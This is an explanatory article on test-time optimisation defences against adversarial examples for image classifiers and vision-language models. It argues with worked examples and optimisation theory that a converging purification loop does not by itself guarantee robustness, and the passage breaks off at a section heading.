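# Adversarial defences that optimise at test time without convergence guarantees

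## How defences that optimise at test time work

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In image classification, the usual setting, an attacker alters the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a neural network that labelled the original correctly mislabels the altered copy, often with high confidence. Most defences act before the model goes into use. In adversarial training, the best known of them, developers train the network on adversarial examples as well as clean images, and its parameters then stay fixed.

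When an input arrives, test-time optimisation defences run an iterative optimisation on it, or on the model's parameters for that input, before the classifier labels it. The optimisation is usually gradient descent, which repeatedly computes the direction in which some function falls fastest and moves a small distance that way. The function tends to have many local minima and the procedure stops after a fixed number of steps, so the end point depends on the starting point, which the attacker can influence. Researchers disagree about what evidence could show that such a procedure makes a classifier robust.

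*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) compares each of nine defences of this kind with its static model, meaning the underlying classifier without the test-time procedure. According to the slides for that paper, these defences are appealing because a static model treats every input alike, while a procedure that reacts to each input might leave clean images nearly untouched and correct the attacked ones.

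### Attacks and how to score them

Let x be a clean image, y its true label and f the classifier. The attacker adds a perturbation δ, and the system receives x′ = x + δ. The attacker may choose any δ of size at most ε, the budget, so x′ can be any point in the perturbation ball, the set of all inputs within distance ε of x. The norm used to measure distance must be stated, because an ℓ∞ budget limits the change to each pixel value, while an ℓ2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, the usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, which is eight of the 255 steps between the darkest and brightest values of a colour channel.

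An attack succeeds if it finds one point in the ball that the system labels wrongly. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the system still labels correctly under a stated attack. The attack has to be stated because finding the worst point in the ball is a hard optimisation problem too. A common method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which moves the image step by step in the direction that raises the classification loss and pulls it back whenever it leaves the ball. If PGD misses an adversarial example, the input still counts as correctly labelled. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on accuracy under the strongest possible attack, and a weak attack can leave it far too high.

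Attacks differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the classifier, its parameters and the details of whatever the defence adds, while a black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs for the inputs they submit. In a transfer attack, the attacker crafts adversarial examples on one model and tries them on another. For the defences discussed here, the first model is often the static classifier without the defence. In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses full knowledge of the defence to target the whole defended system.

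Papers use the terms "white-box" and "grey-box" inconsistently. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) concerns defences for CLIP, a model that labels images by matching them against short texts. It runs PGD on CLIP alone and then gives the resulting images to the defences. The paper calls this white-box evaluation, but it is a transfer attack, because the assumed attacker does not know about the defence. Zhang, Luo and Zhang (2023), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Score-Based Optimization*, call the same arrangement grey-box and point out that it is weaker than a white-box attack. The two adaptive attacks in *ATAC* (2025), another paper on CLIP, have access to every component of the defence, including the threshold that switches its correction on and the size of the correction step. Robust accuracy from a test that attacks the model alone measures protection against an attacker who does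 not know that the defence is there.

### The loop

Most of these defences share one skeleton:

z_0 = x′

z_(t+1) = z_t − η ∇J(z_t), for t = 0, 1, …, T − 1

P(x′) = z_T

The loop starts at the received input. At each step it computes the gradient of the inner objective J and moves against it with step size η. After T steps, the classifier takes the result, z_T, and outputs f(z_T). The purifier P is the whole map from received input to cleaned input. J can contain only quantities the defender can compute without the clean image or the true label, such as how unlike a natural image z_t looks, how far it has moved from x′, or how confident the classifier is. The attacker tries to increase a different function, the classification loss.

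The loop can also act on variables other than pixels. Some defences put a generator G in front of the classifier. G is a network that turns a short list of numbers, the latent code z, into an image. J then measures the gap between G(z) and x′, and the classifier receives G(z_T). Because x′ enters through the objective, the loop need not start from it. Other defences change the model instead of the image. They start from the trained parameters, take gradient steps on an objective computed from x′, and classify x′ with the adjusted parameters. Prompt tuning, used with models such as CLIP, adjusts only the prompts that the model compares with the image. Croce and colleagues divide all these defences into input purification and model adaptation.

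The choice of which variable to optimise can affect stability. *Fast Test-Time Refinement for Robust Learned Image Compression* (2026) applies the idea to neural networks that compress images, and optimises the input. The scale of latent codes differs between models, which can make the updates unstable, whereas pixel values always lie in a known range.

### One defence step by step

ScoreOpt, the defence that Zhang and colleagues propose, keeps close to the skeleton. It treats the received image as a corrupted measurement of an unknown clean one and looks for the clean image that best explains it. By Bayes' rule,

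p(x | x′) ∝ p(x) · p(x′ | x).

The left side is the posterior, the probability that a candidate x is the original given that x′ arrived. Maximising it is the same as minimising −log p(x) − log p(x′ | x). The prior term, −log p(x), is large when x is improbable in itself, and the fidelity term, −log p(x′ | x), is large when x′ is unlikely given x.

For the prior, ScoreOpt uses a diffusion model, a generative network trained to remove Gaussian noise from images. Such a model does not give p(x) directly. Zhang and colleagues go through a chain of upper bounds and arrive at a quantity that they can compute:

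prior term = average of ‖D(z + σe) − z‖²

Here e is random Gaussian noise, σ is a noise level drawn at random from a range, and D is the diffusion model used as a one-step denoiser. The expression measures how much the candidate image changes when noise is added and then removed. This process leaves an ordinary image nearly intact but tends to erase fine patterns that natural images lack. Such patterns therefore make the change larger, and the gradient steps that reduce it remove them from the candidate. The derivation also produces a weight for each noise level, which Zhang and colleagues set to 1 for convenience and performance, so the loop minimises a stand-in for the prior's negative logarithm.

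The fidelity term is harder to justify, because p(x′ | x) describes what the attacker does, and the defender has no information about that. Zhang and colleagues try three heuristics:

- They leave the term out. Only the starting point, z_0 = x′, then ties the result to the received image.
- They assume that the perturbation is Gaussian, which gives a squared distance λ‖z − x′‖² with a weight λ to tune.
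- They compare denoised versions of the two images, ‖D(z + σe₁) − D(x′ + σe₂)‖², which they call score regularisation and which needs no separate weight.

In their experiments, a long run without the regularisation term moves the image towards the most typical images under the diffusion model. The original content fades, and accuracy falls on both clean and attacked inputs. Using squared distance as the term keeps clean accuracy high but lowers robust accuracy considerably, as might be expected, since it pulls the image back towards the attacker's version. With score regularisation, both accuracies level off as the number of steps increases.

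In its basic form the algorithm then runs as follows.

1. Set z_0 to the received image.
2. Draw a noise level σ and two samples of noise, e₁ and e₂.
3. Add the first sample to the current image and the second to the received image, and denoise both.
4. Compute the gradient of the prior and fidelity terms with respect to the current image, and take one step against it.
5. After M rounds, pass the current image to the classifier.

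A variant takes its gradient steps on the noisy copy of the image and denoises the result once at the end of each round. In both versions every round draws fresh noise, so two runs on the same image follow different paths.

Zhang and colleagues describe the target as a point of locally maximal posterior likelihood. A better explanation of x′ may therefore lie elsewhere, and a few noisy steps may not reach even the nearest peak. Their published settings vary with the attack and use between 3 and 20 steps of Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent that adjusts its own step sizes. On CIFAR-10, for the basic algorithm and the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, they ran 5 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 against an attack aimed at the defence, and 20 steps at 0.01, with lower noise levels, against a transfer attack. Strictly, these are two different purifiers, and a defender in practice does not know which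 attack is coming. However, they report that changing the settings usually made little difference to robustness.

### Other families

**Projection onto a generator's range.** The defence searches for the latent code whose generated image is closest to the received one, on the theory that a generator trained on clean images cannot easily reproduce an adversarial pattern. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018) introduced an early version, *Defense-GAN*. They call the problem "highly non-convex" and run the search from several random starting codes, because different starts end in different local minima. In *Invert and Defend*, Lin, Samangouei and colleagues (2019) train a second network to guess a good starting code from the received image. In *Adversarial Purification by Consistency-aware Latent Space Optimization on Data Manifolds*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) replace the older generator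 with a consistency model, a relative of diffusion models that produces an image in one pass. Their defence, CMAP, optimises several latent codes at once and takes a vote among the resulting labels.

In **energy minimisation**, a network learns an energy function that is low for natural images, and the defence repeatedly adjusts the input to lower its energy. According to Croce and colleagues, the version by Yoon and colleagues (2021) first adds noise to the input and averages the classifier's output over ten runs.

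Counter-perturbation defences add their own perturbation to the input, found by much the same methods as the attacker's. Wu and colleagues (2021) perturb the image to raise the classifier's loss summed over all classes, expecting this to change a wrong label more easily than a right one. Mao and colleagues (2021) find the small change that best restores agreement between differently transformed copies of the image. Alfarra and colleagues (2022) perturb the image to raise the classifier's confidence in the label it gave first.

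*TAME* (2026), a prompt-tuning defence for vision-language models, optimises the prompts for each test image and leaves the pixels unchanged.

Some defences use the optimisation loop to change the classifier's parameters or activations. Chen and colleagues (2021) add an offset to each layer's output and choose the offsets to make the layer's activity more like its activity on ordinary data.

The number of optimisation steps varies widely. Of the nine defences that Croce and colleagues studied, five use gradient descent, taking between one and 40 steps. Generator-based methods take far more.

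| Defence | What the loop changes | Starting point | Steps | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScoreOpt | Pixels | Received image | 3 to 20 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Defense-GAN | Latent code | Random, usually 10 restarts | Usually 200 per restart | Samangouei and colleagues |
| InvGAN | Latent code | Guess by a trained network | 200 or 1,000 | Lin and colleagues |
| CMAP | Several latent codes | Random | 200 or 300 | Zhang and colleagues |
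| Wu and colleagues | Pixels | Random point near the received image | 20 | Croce and colleagues |
| Yoon and colleagues | Pixels | Received image plus noise | 10, in each of 10 runs | Croce and colleagues |
| TAME | Prompts | Initial prompts | 1, 2 or 4 | *TAME* |

One reason to take few optimisation steps is to save time. Croce and colleagues found that classifying an image took between 2 and 518 times as long with the defence as with the static model. A few steps are also often enough in the papers' own tests. Most of the gain in *TAME* comes from the first step, and in *Fast Test-Time Refinement for Robust Learned Image Compression* a single large step in the direction of the gradient's sign can replace a run of 100 steps.

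More steps can also weaken the defence. Samangouei and colleagues found that accuracy under attack falls after a certain number of iterations, because the generated image begins to reproduce the adversarial noise. Zhang and colleagues warn of the same effect in CMAP and add a term to the objective to limit it. In such cases the number of steps is part of the defence's design, and the defence deliberately gives the classifier an image that does not minimise the gap between the generated and received images.

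### Three claims about the end point

People who say that such a defence "converges" may mean any of three things. The first is that z_t approaches a fixed point, or at least a point where the gradient of J is zero, as T grows. A theorem that states this, with its assumptions and rate, is a convergence guarantee. The second, a recovery guarantee, is that the iterations settle near the clean input, so that the distance between P(x′) and x stays below a known bound. The third is that the label f(P(x′)) is the same for every x′ in the perturbation ball, and a proof of this for a given input is a certificate.

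A one-dimensional example shows that a defence's iterations can converge without making the label robust. Let J(z) = (z² − 1)², which has minima at −1 and 1 and a peak between them at 0, and let the classifier label a number by its sign. The clean input is 0.1, and the attacker may move it by up to 0.2. Without an attack, gradient descent on J with a step size of 0.1 runs from 0.1 to 1, and the label is "positive". If the attacker submits −0.1 instead, gradient descent runs just as smoothly to −1, J again falls to zero, and the label is "negative". The iterations converge in both cases, but the attacked input ends 1.1 away from the clean one, although the attacker moved it by only 0.2, and a change within the attacker's limit has flipped the label.

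Recovery alone does not guarantee a constant label either. If the purifier always returns a point within distance r of the clean input, the label is safe only if the static model gives the same label to every point within that distance. A label can also stay constant when the iterations never converge, for instance if they remain inside the region of a single class. A constant label may still be wrong. A purifier that returned the same picture of a cat for every input would pass the test on every ball, so a certificate protects accuracy only where the defended system labels the clean input correctly.

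## What a falling loss curve shows and what it leaves open

Instead of a proof, papers on these defences usually offer evidence that the loop behaves well, such as a loss that falls and flattens, a shrinking gradient, or repeated runs that give nearly the same result. This evidence covers only the inputs that were tested, while a claim of robustness covers every input an attacker could submit. The one-dimensional example shows how far the evidence can fall short of the claim.

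### Two runs with the same loss curve

Divide the objective of that example by four, which gives J(z) = (z² − 1)²/4, and keep the step size at 0.1. The minima stay at −1 and 1, the peak stays at 0, and the classifier still labels a number by its sign. The gradient is now z³ − z, so each step replaces z with

z − 0.1(z³ − z) = z(1.1 − 0.1z²).

| Step | Run from 0.1 | Run from −0.1 | Loss in both runs | Size of gradient in both runs |
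|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | −0.100 | 0.2450 | 0.099 |
| 10 | 0.253 | −0.253 | 0.2190 | 0.237 |
| 20 | 0.570 | −0.570 | 0.1139 | 0.385 |
| 30 | 0.890 | −0.890 | 0.0107 | 0.185 |
| 40 | 0.986 | −0.986 | 0.0002 | 0.028 |

J depends only on z², so reversing the sign of the starting point reverses the sign of every later point and leaves every loss value unchanged. Both runs have the same loss curve and approach zero loss and zero gradient, but they end with different labels.

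The update formula also shows that this defence does not improve the classifier. The factor 1.1 − 0.1z² is positive whenever z lies between about −3.3 and 3.3, so no step changes the sign of z within that range. However many steps the loop takes, the defended classifier gives each of these inputs the same label as the static model, and its decision boundary, where the label changes, stays at 0.

A minimum's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which the iterations end at that minimum. Here the basin of 1 includes the positive numbers up to about 3.3, and the basin of −1 includes their negatives. Once the loop has converged, the label depends only on which basin the received input was in. The attacker chooses that input, and therefore the basin, within the budget.

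Robustness then depends on how much of the data lies close to a basin boundary. An attacker with a budget of 0.2 can push any clean input between −0.2 and 0.2 across the boundary at 0. If the clean inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, a fifth of them fall in that range, and robust accuracy is 80%. If every clean input lies within 0.1 of one of the minima, robust accuracy is 100%. The objective, the step size and the loss curve from any given starting point are the same in both cases.

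The loop can help when the basin boundary differs from the static model's decision boundary. Suppose the static model switches labels at 0.3 instead of 0, the clean input is 1, and the budget is 0.8. The attacker can move the input to 0.2, which the static model labels "negative", but the loop moves it back to 1 and restores the right label. The loop helps here because the basin boundary is better placed than the decision boundary, and it would do harm if the basin boundary were worse placed.

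If the budget rises to 1.1, the loss falls to zero whether or not the loop repairs the input, and the outcome depends on what the attacker knows. An attacker who targets the static model and stops as soon as its label flips might submit 0.25, which the loop repairs. An attacker who knows about the loop submits −0.1, which the loop carries to −1.

### What each kind of evidence supports

A loss curve that falls and then flattens shows that the step size suits the objective on the inputs tested, and that more steps of the same kind would lower the loss very little. It does not show that the loop has reached a minimum. The run that starts at 0.1 lowers its loss by only 11% in the first ten steps, and a run from 0.001 would barely lower it at all. A short loop that starts near a basin boundary can therefore produce a flat curve while the loss is still near a local maximum.

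A small gradient means that J is nearly level at the current point, which may be near a minimum, a maximum or a saddle point (a minimum along some directions and a maximum along others). In the example, the gradient is 0.028 after 40 steps, close to the minimum, but only 0.001 at z = 0.001, right beside the peak. A loop that stops when the gradient falls below 0.01 would immediately return that second input almost unchanged, although inputs so close to the peak are the most exposed to an attacker.

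If repeated runs give the same result, the loop's own randomness matters little for that input. Ten runs that start at −0.1, each shifted by a different random amount of up to 0.05, all end at −1, even though the clean input was 0.1. Getting the same result from widely separated starting points is better evidence that the loop has found the lowest point available. However, in defences that search a generator's latent codes, the objective includes the received image, so every restart may find the same best match for an image that the attacker has altered.

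Error bars have the same limitation. Zhang and colleagues report means and standard deviations over five trials of ScoreOpt. Robust accuracy on 512 CIFAR-10 images is 82.85% ± 0.26 for the basic version and 90.59% ± 0.08 for a variant, under an attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 that replaces the defence's derivative with a simpler one. Under a second attack, whose gradients pass through a one-step approximation of the defence, they report 67.68% ± 0.29 for the same type of classifier. Their settings for the loop also vary with the attack, so the attack alone may not fully explain the difference. Even so, the results under the two attacks differ by at least 15 points, although every standard deviation is below 0.3 points.

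Zhang and colleagues take the plateau in accuracy with more steps as a sign that the optimisation is effective. A plot of accuracy is better evidence than a loss curve, because accuracy depends directly on the predicted labels. But the robust accuracy curve comes from the first of the two attacks, so it shows only that further steps seldom change the labels of images made by that attack.

### When the loop strengthens the wrong label

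The loop has no access to an image's true class, so a falling loss does not show that the image is moving towards the right label. This holds even if real inner objectives, unlike the one in the example, carry information about natural images. Zhang and colleagues reason that a lower loss means a more natural-looking image, which classifiers should label correctly, provided that the image moves towards a peak of the natural-image distribution *with the same true class*. The defender cannot check that condition. In the example, the end points −1 and 1 score equally on every measure that the defender can compute.

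*Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries* (Alfarra et al., 2021) describes the real defence closest to the example. It adds a layer that only increases the classifier's confidence in its top prediction. If the attack has already changed that prediction, the layer makes the classifier more confident in a mistake. Croce and colleagues conclude that the defended model has the same decision boundary as the static model, apart from rare numerical effects that disappear with smaller steps.

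To test this, they used RayS, an attack that relies only on predicted labels and so is unaffected by inflated confidence. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 66.6% both with and without the defence. Alfarra and colleagues had reported 79.2% for the defended model under a different set of attacks.

Something similar can happen to clean images. Mirza, D’Orazio and colleagues (2026), in *A Provable Energy-Guided Test-Time Defense Boosting Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, propose a defence called ET3, which takes gradient steps on the pixels to lower an energy computed from the classifier's own outputs. If f_k(x) is the classifier's score for label k, the energy is

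E(x) = −log Σ_k exp f_k(x).

The largest score dominates the sum, so the energy falls when that score rises, whichever label it belongs to. In many of their tests on CLIP, Mirza and colleagues compute the energy over about 21,000 labels. With so many labels to choose from, one adversarially trained version of CLIP often assigned pictures of cats and dogs to "pet food" in a preliminary analysis, even without an attack or a defence. ET3 then amplifies the features of pet food. For one such model, average clean accuracy over 14 datasets falls from 61.85% to 58.59% when ET3 uses the long list of labels, but rises slightly, to 62.24%, when it uses only each dataset's own labels.

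Designing a defence to converge does not guarantee robustness either. Kang and colleagues (2021) built a network with a layer whose state follows a differential equation towards stable equilibria, points to which the state returns after a small disturbance. Croce and colleagues tested it on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with attacks made on the static model, which has a robust accuracy of 53.9%. With images from AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, the defended model appeared to reach 60.9%. But AutoAttack stops changing an image once the static model mislabels it, and returns the original image when it fails. With images from an attack that kept raising the loss, accuracy was 52.2%, slightly lower than with no defence. The difference between these attacks corresponds to the difference between submitting 0.25 and −0.1 in the one-dimensional example.

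In many tests of vision-language defences, the attacker works only on the undefended model, as in *Beyond False Stability*. The same is true of the main experiments in *T-VSS* (2026), another defence for such models, though the paper warns that attackers who know about the adaptation procedure can target it.

Mirza and colleagues test ET3 inside LLaVA, a model that uses CLIP's image encoder to caption images and answer questions about them. They average captioning and question-answering scores over four datasets. With the ordinary encoder, the average score under attack is 0.9 without ET3, 16.7 with ET3 if the attacker does not know about the defence, and 4.5 if the attacker does. With an encoder already trained against attacks of 4/255, the scores are 19.7, 30.9 and 28.6. An attacker who knows about ET3 therefore removes most of its benefit with the ordinary encoder, but only about a fifth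 of it with the robust one.

### When more steps do not help

Running the loop for longer can do harm, which we would not expect if convergence were the source of protection. Tang, Fan and Yezzi (2019) found this in *An Adaptive View of Adversarial Robustness from Test-time Smoothing Defense*, an early study of a simpler kind of defence that smooths attacked images before classifying them. They used 39,156 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection in 1,000 classes, all of which a standard network labelled correctly. They attacked the images with 20 steps of PGD on the undefended network and then varied the strength of the smoothing. One of their methods, anisotropic diffusion, repeatedly blends each pixel with its neighbours but blends less across strong edges.

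As the number of smoothing iterations increased, accuracy rose to a peak and then fell, probably because smoothing removes first the perturbation and then the details the classifier relies on. The image becomes smoother throughout, so a plot of smoothness would show steady progress both before and after the peak in accuracy.

The best stopping point also varied from image to image. For each attacked image, Tang and colleagues recorded the smallest number of iterations, up to 30, that restored the right label. Under the weaker attack, with a budget of 0.01, accuracy was 72.2% when every image got the same number of iterations and 83.6% when the number was chosen for each image. Under an attack with a budget of 0.05, the figures were 55.5% and 70.1%.

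These gains are upper bounds from a simulation. The calculation counts an image as defended if any of the 30 results is right, and checking this requires the true label. An image counts as a success even if its predicted label keeps changing as the smoothing continues and is right only once. Tang and colleagues left the design of a usable stopping rule to future work.

They also held the defence fixed and gave the attacker between 1 and 100 steps. Accuracy fell and stayed low without the defence, but with it accuracy fell and then recovered, so beyond a certain point, extra steps weakened the attack. An adaptive attacker could avoid this by keeping whichever earlier version of the image best fooled the defended system. The recovery suggests that the attack was aimed at the wrong target, and the accuracy figures above have the same weakness.

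A more recent comparison uses ET3, which normally takes only two steps and keeps the result within a fixed ℓ2 distance of the received image. The supplement to *A Provable Energy-Guided Test-Time Defense Boosting Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* includes a one-step version. The table gives average accuracy (%) over 14 datasets for four versions of CLIP. TeCoA and FARE are methods for adversarially training the image encoder, and the fraction is the budget used in that training. The attacks have a budget of 4/255 and do not account for ET3. ET3 computes its energy with the long list of labels throughout.

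| Encoder | Clean, no defence | Clean, one step | Clean, two steps | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, one step | Attacked, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 61.42 | 58.52 | 58.33 | 27.66 | 39.94 | 39.96 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 55.69 | 54.96 | 54.71 | 32.85 | 40.56 | 41.41 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 67.57 | 64.09 | 63.57 | 20.39 | 32.00 | 32.13 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 61.85 | 59.08 | 58.59 | 32.77 | 39.16 | 39.06 |

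One step gives nearly the same robust accuracy as two, but the single step is longer. For TeCoA, Mirza and colleagues used a step size of 5 for one step and 2.5 for two, with a maximum distance of 5 in both cases. The comparison therefore cannot show what a second step adds to the first.

The effect on clean accuracy is less certain. In the table, one step reduces it slightly less than two steps do for every encoder. Elsewhere in the supplement, however, clean accuracy with one step is 55.34% for the first encoder and 53.52% for the second, and these drops are roughly twice as large as those with two steps. The supplement does not explain the discrepancy. Robust accuracy is a little higher in those results, at 40.72% and 42.75%, so the finding that one step protects about as well as two holds whichever set is right.

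On LLaVA, when attackers are unaware of the defence, the average score is 0.4 to 3.5 points higher with one step than with two for all five encoders tested. The optimisation has not meaningfully converged after a single step, so the protection in these tests must come from the step's direction and length. The theorem in the paper by Mirza and colleagues is also stated for a single step.

### What convergence curves are good for

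Convergence curves are still worth publishing because they can reveal that the optimisation loop is doing nothing. If the loss does not fall, the classifier may be receiving almost the same image that the attacker sent, in which case the defence only adds running time to the static model. Any reported gain in robustness would then need another explanation, such as added noise or an attack that fails for numerical reasons.

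Loss curves also help with debugging. A programmer who gets the sign of the update wrong will see the loss rise. In the one-dimensional example, raising the step size from 0.1 to 1.1 makes the iterations bounce from one side of the minimum to the other without settling, and this is obvious from the curve after a few steps. Curves for individual images are more useful than an average, since an average can fall smoothly while some inputs stay stuck near a peak.

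A tester can also use convergence curves to simplify an attack. To attack Wu and colleagues' 20-step defence, Croce and colleagues built adversarial examples against a 5-step version and then tried them on the full defence. This shortcut works best when the remaining 15 steps change little, and a convergence curve gives an early indication of whether they do.

The tester has to vary the starting point to learn about basins. A simple check is to run the loop from many points in the perturbation ball around a clean image and record the final labels. In the example, a sweep from −0.1 to 0.3 around the clean input of 0.1 finds the change of label immediately. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so thousands of random starting points may all end at the right label even when a directed search finds one that does not.

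## What a proof of robustness through convergence would need

Unlike a test from sampled starting points, a proof can cover the whole perturbation ball. A proof that relies on convergence has to lead from the update rule to the final label, and it needs seven things:

1. Stationarity: the loop approaches a point where the gradient of J is zero.
2. Global convergence: that point is a global minimum of J.
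3. Recovery: for a clean input, the minimum lies near that input.
4. Uniformity: the bounds hold, with the same constants, for every point in the ball.
5. Stability: when the received input moves by ε, the minimum moves by no more than a known amount.
6. Margin: the static model gives a single label to all images within a known distance of the clean one.
7. Finite steps and randomness: the result holds for the number of steps and the noise that the defence really uses.

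Optimisation theory deals mainly with stationarity and global convergence. An ordinary convergence theorem does not establish the other requirements, which concern how the end point depends on the received image and what the classifier outputs for that end point.

### Reaching a stationary point

The inner objective J is L-smooth if its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. With a step size η of at most 1/L, each step then lowers the loss by a guaranteed amount:

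J(z_(t+1)) ≤ J(z_t) − (η/2)‖∇J(z_t)‖².

Over T steps, the loss cannot fall by more than the gap between its starting value and inf J, the greatest lower bound on its values. At least one of the T gradients must therefore be small:

smallest ‖∇J(z_t)‖² ≤ 2(J(z_0) − inf J)/(ηT).

The bound tends to zero slowly as T grows. With a gap of 10 and a step size of 0.01, it is 400 after 5 steps and 50 after 40, so the gradient norm could still be 20 after 5 steps and about 7 after 40. Guaranteeing a norm of at most 0.1 would take 200,000 steps, while the defences described earlier take between one and 1,000 in a single run.

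A sharper analysis improves the bounds only a little. *The exact worst-case convergence rate of the gradient method* (Abbaszadehpeivasti, de Klerk and Zamani, 2021) derives the best possible bound for step sizes up to 1/L. With L = 100 and the same gap and step size, it bounds the smallest squared gradient norm at about 235 after 5 steps and 33 after 40. The paper also constructs a one-variable function that attains the bound. In the five-step case, the function's loss falls in equal steps from 10 to about 1.2, while its gradient norm stays at 15.3. The loss can therefore drop by 88% without the loop getting any closer to meeting a test based on the gradient.

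The bound also applies to the smallest gradient along the path, but the classifier receives the last point. When gradient descent on the double well (z² − 1)²/4 starts at z = 0.1 with a step size of 0.1, the smallest gradient in the first 30 steps is at the starting point, near the local maximum at z = 0.

The usual convergence rate also assumes L-smoothness, which the double well lacks because its curvature grows without limit away from the centre. In *Convex and Non-convex Optimization Under Generalized Smoothness*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2023) prove the same rate for a wider class of functions that includes polynomials like this one, provided the step size is small enough for the loss at the starting point. In a defence, the attacker influences that loss, so the step size must be small enough for every point in the ball.

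### Reaching a global minimum

Theorists settle for stationary points because global minima are hard to find. According to *Convex Until Proven Guilty* (2017), the time needed to approximate the global minimum of a smooth function generally grows exponentially with the number of variables, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 variables. A proof therefore needs an assumption about the shape of J.

The classic choice is strong convexity, which requires J to curve upwards by at least a fixed amount μ in every direction and at every point. J then has exactly one minimum, and a gradient step with η at most 1/L multiplies the distance to it by at most 1 − ημ.

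The Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition is weaker. For some fixed μ > 0 and every z, it requires

½‖∇J(z)‖² ≥ μ(J(z) − inf J).

Under the PL condition, every stationary point is a global minimum, although J need not be convex and may have many minimisers. *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (2023) proves that if J is also L-smooth, at most a fraction (1 − ημ)^T of the initial gap to the lowest loss remains after T steps. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) adds that the iterates converge to a point at a geometric rate. Abbaszadehpeivasti, de Klerk and Zamani (2022), in *Conditions for linear convergence of the gradient method for non-convex optimization*, show that PL is also necessary for geometric convergence to the lowest loss.

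The double well violates PL at 0, where the gradient is zero but the loss is 1/4 above the minimum. Any realistic image prior is likely to have the same problem. The proof in *Smooth, globally Polyak–Łojasiewicz functions are nonlinear least-squares* (Boumal, Criscitiello and Rebjock, 2026) implies that if an infinitely differentiable function on Euclidean space satisfies PL everywhere, its minimisers form one connected set. A prior with separate low regions for cats and dogs, divided by a ridge of improbable images, therefore cannot satisfy PL. If a prior does satisfy PL and its minimisers include images of both classes, the classifier's decision boundary must cross the connected set, and the loop carries some inputs exactly onto the boundary.

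PL is also awkward to use. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2026) list the main criticisms in *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper*, a retrospective on their 2016 article that named the condition. They know of no simple way to check the condition, the constant μ can be extremely small, and the sum of two PL functions need not be PL.

When μ is small, the geometric rate guarantees little progress in a short run. The function z² + 3 sin² z is a standard example of a non-convex PL function, with μ = 1/32. Its curvature never exceeds 8, so the largest step size the theorem allows is 1/8. With that step size, the theorem guarantees a fall of only 14% in the loss gap after 40 steps.

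The problem with sums matters because many defences add a fidelity term to a prior. Suppose the prior is z² + 3 sin² z, whose only minimum is at 0, and the fidelity term is ½(z − 4.5)² for a received input of 4.5. Both terms satisfy PL, but their sum has two minima, near 0.58 and 2.47. Gradient descent from 4.5 with small steps stops near 2.47, where the loss is about 9.3, and misses the global minimum near 0.58, where the loss is about 8.9.

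Karimi and colleagues report that PL cannot hold globally for standard neural-network training objectives, which have stationary points that are not optimal. Those objectives are functions of the network's weights, while a purifier usually varies pixels or latent codes. *A Linearly Convergent GAN Inversion-based Algorithm for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions* (Thaker, Giampouras and Vidal, 2023) states that PL also fails globally when a loop searches a generator's latent codes, and assumes a related condition only along the path of the iterations. Karimi and colleagues mention PLNets, which are designed to satisfy PL in their inputs, as one solution. Diffusion models and energy networks have no such guarantee, and even a PLNet used as a prior could lose the property once the defender adds a fidelity term.

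### A unique minimum that leaves the label exposed

Suppose a defender did have a strongly convex objective. The double well can be turned into one by adding a fidelity term with weight λ, where x′ is the received input:

J(z) = (z² − 1)²/4 + (λ/2)(z − x′)².

As *Optimization with First Order Algorithms* (2024) explains, a quadratic term of this kind makes any convex function strongly convex. It does the same for a non-convex function if λ is larger than the magnitude of the function's most negative curvature. The curvature of the double well is 3z² − 1, which is never below −1, so setting λ = 2 raises the total curvature to 3z² + 1, which is at least 1 everywhere. For each received input, the objective now has a single minimum, and gradient descent with small enough steps reaches it from any starting point.

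At the minimum, z³ + z = 2x′. The left side has the same sign as z, so the minimum always has the same sign as the received input. A classifier that labels numbers by their sign therefore gives every input the same label with or without the loop. The clean input 0.1 goes to 0.193 and the attacked input −0.1 goes to −0.193. The attack still flips the label, even though the loop is guaranteed to converge globally.

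The loop even pushes the two inputs apart: they were 0.2 apart on arrival and are 0.386 apart at the end. Differentiating z³ + z = 2x′ shows why. The minimum moves at the rate

dz/dx′ = 2/(3z² + 1),

which is 2 at the decision boundary, where z = 0, and ½ at the former minima, −1 and 1. The loop doubles small perturbations near the boundary and halves them near −1 and 1.

Changing the fidelity weight λ does not remove the problem. For any λ above 1, the rate at the boundary is λ/(λ − 1), which is 5 for λ = 1.25 and about 1.1 for λ = 10. A large λ keeps the amplification small, but only because it keeps the output close to the received input. As λ falls towards 1, the rate grows without limit, and below 1 two basins appear for inputs near the boundary. The jump between basins in the original double well is the extreme case of this amplification.

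### Recovering the clean input

Convergence theorems show that the output is near a minimum of J. The proof also needs a bound on the distance between that minimum and the clean input, starting with the case without an attack. In the original double well, the loop moves a clean input of 0.1 to 1, while in the convex version it moves the input by only 0.093. A generator that cannot reproduce a photograph exactly also causes this kind of error before any attack.

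The PL condition also allows the minimisers to form a whole valley. The function J(z₁, z₂) = z₂²/2 satisfies the condition with μ = 1, and its minimisers are all the points with z₂ = 0. Gradient descent from a received point (a, b) converges to (a, 0), so it removes any perturbation of the second coordinate but leaves any perturbation of the first unchanged. An image prior likewise leaves the perturbation in place if it scores the attacked image as highly as the clean one.

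### Covering every point in the ball

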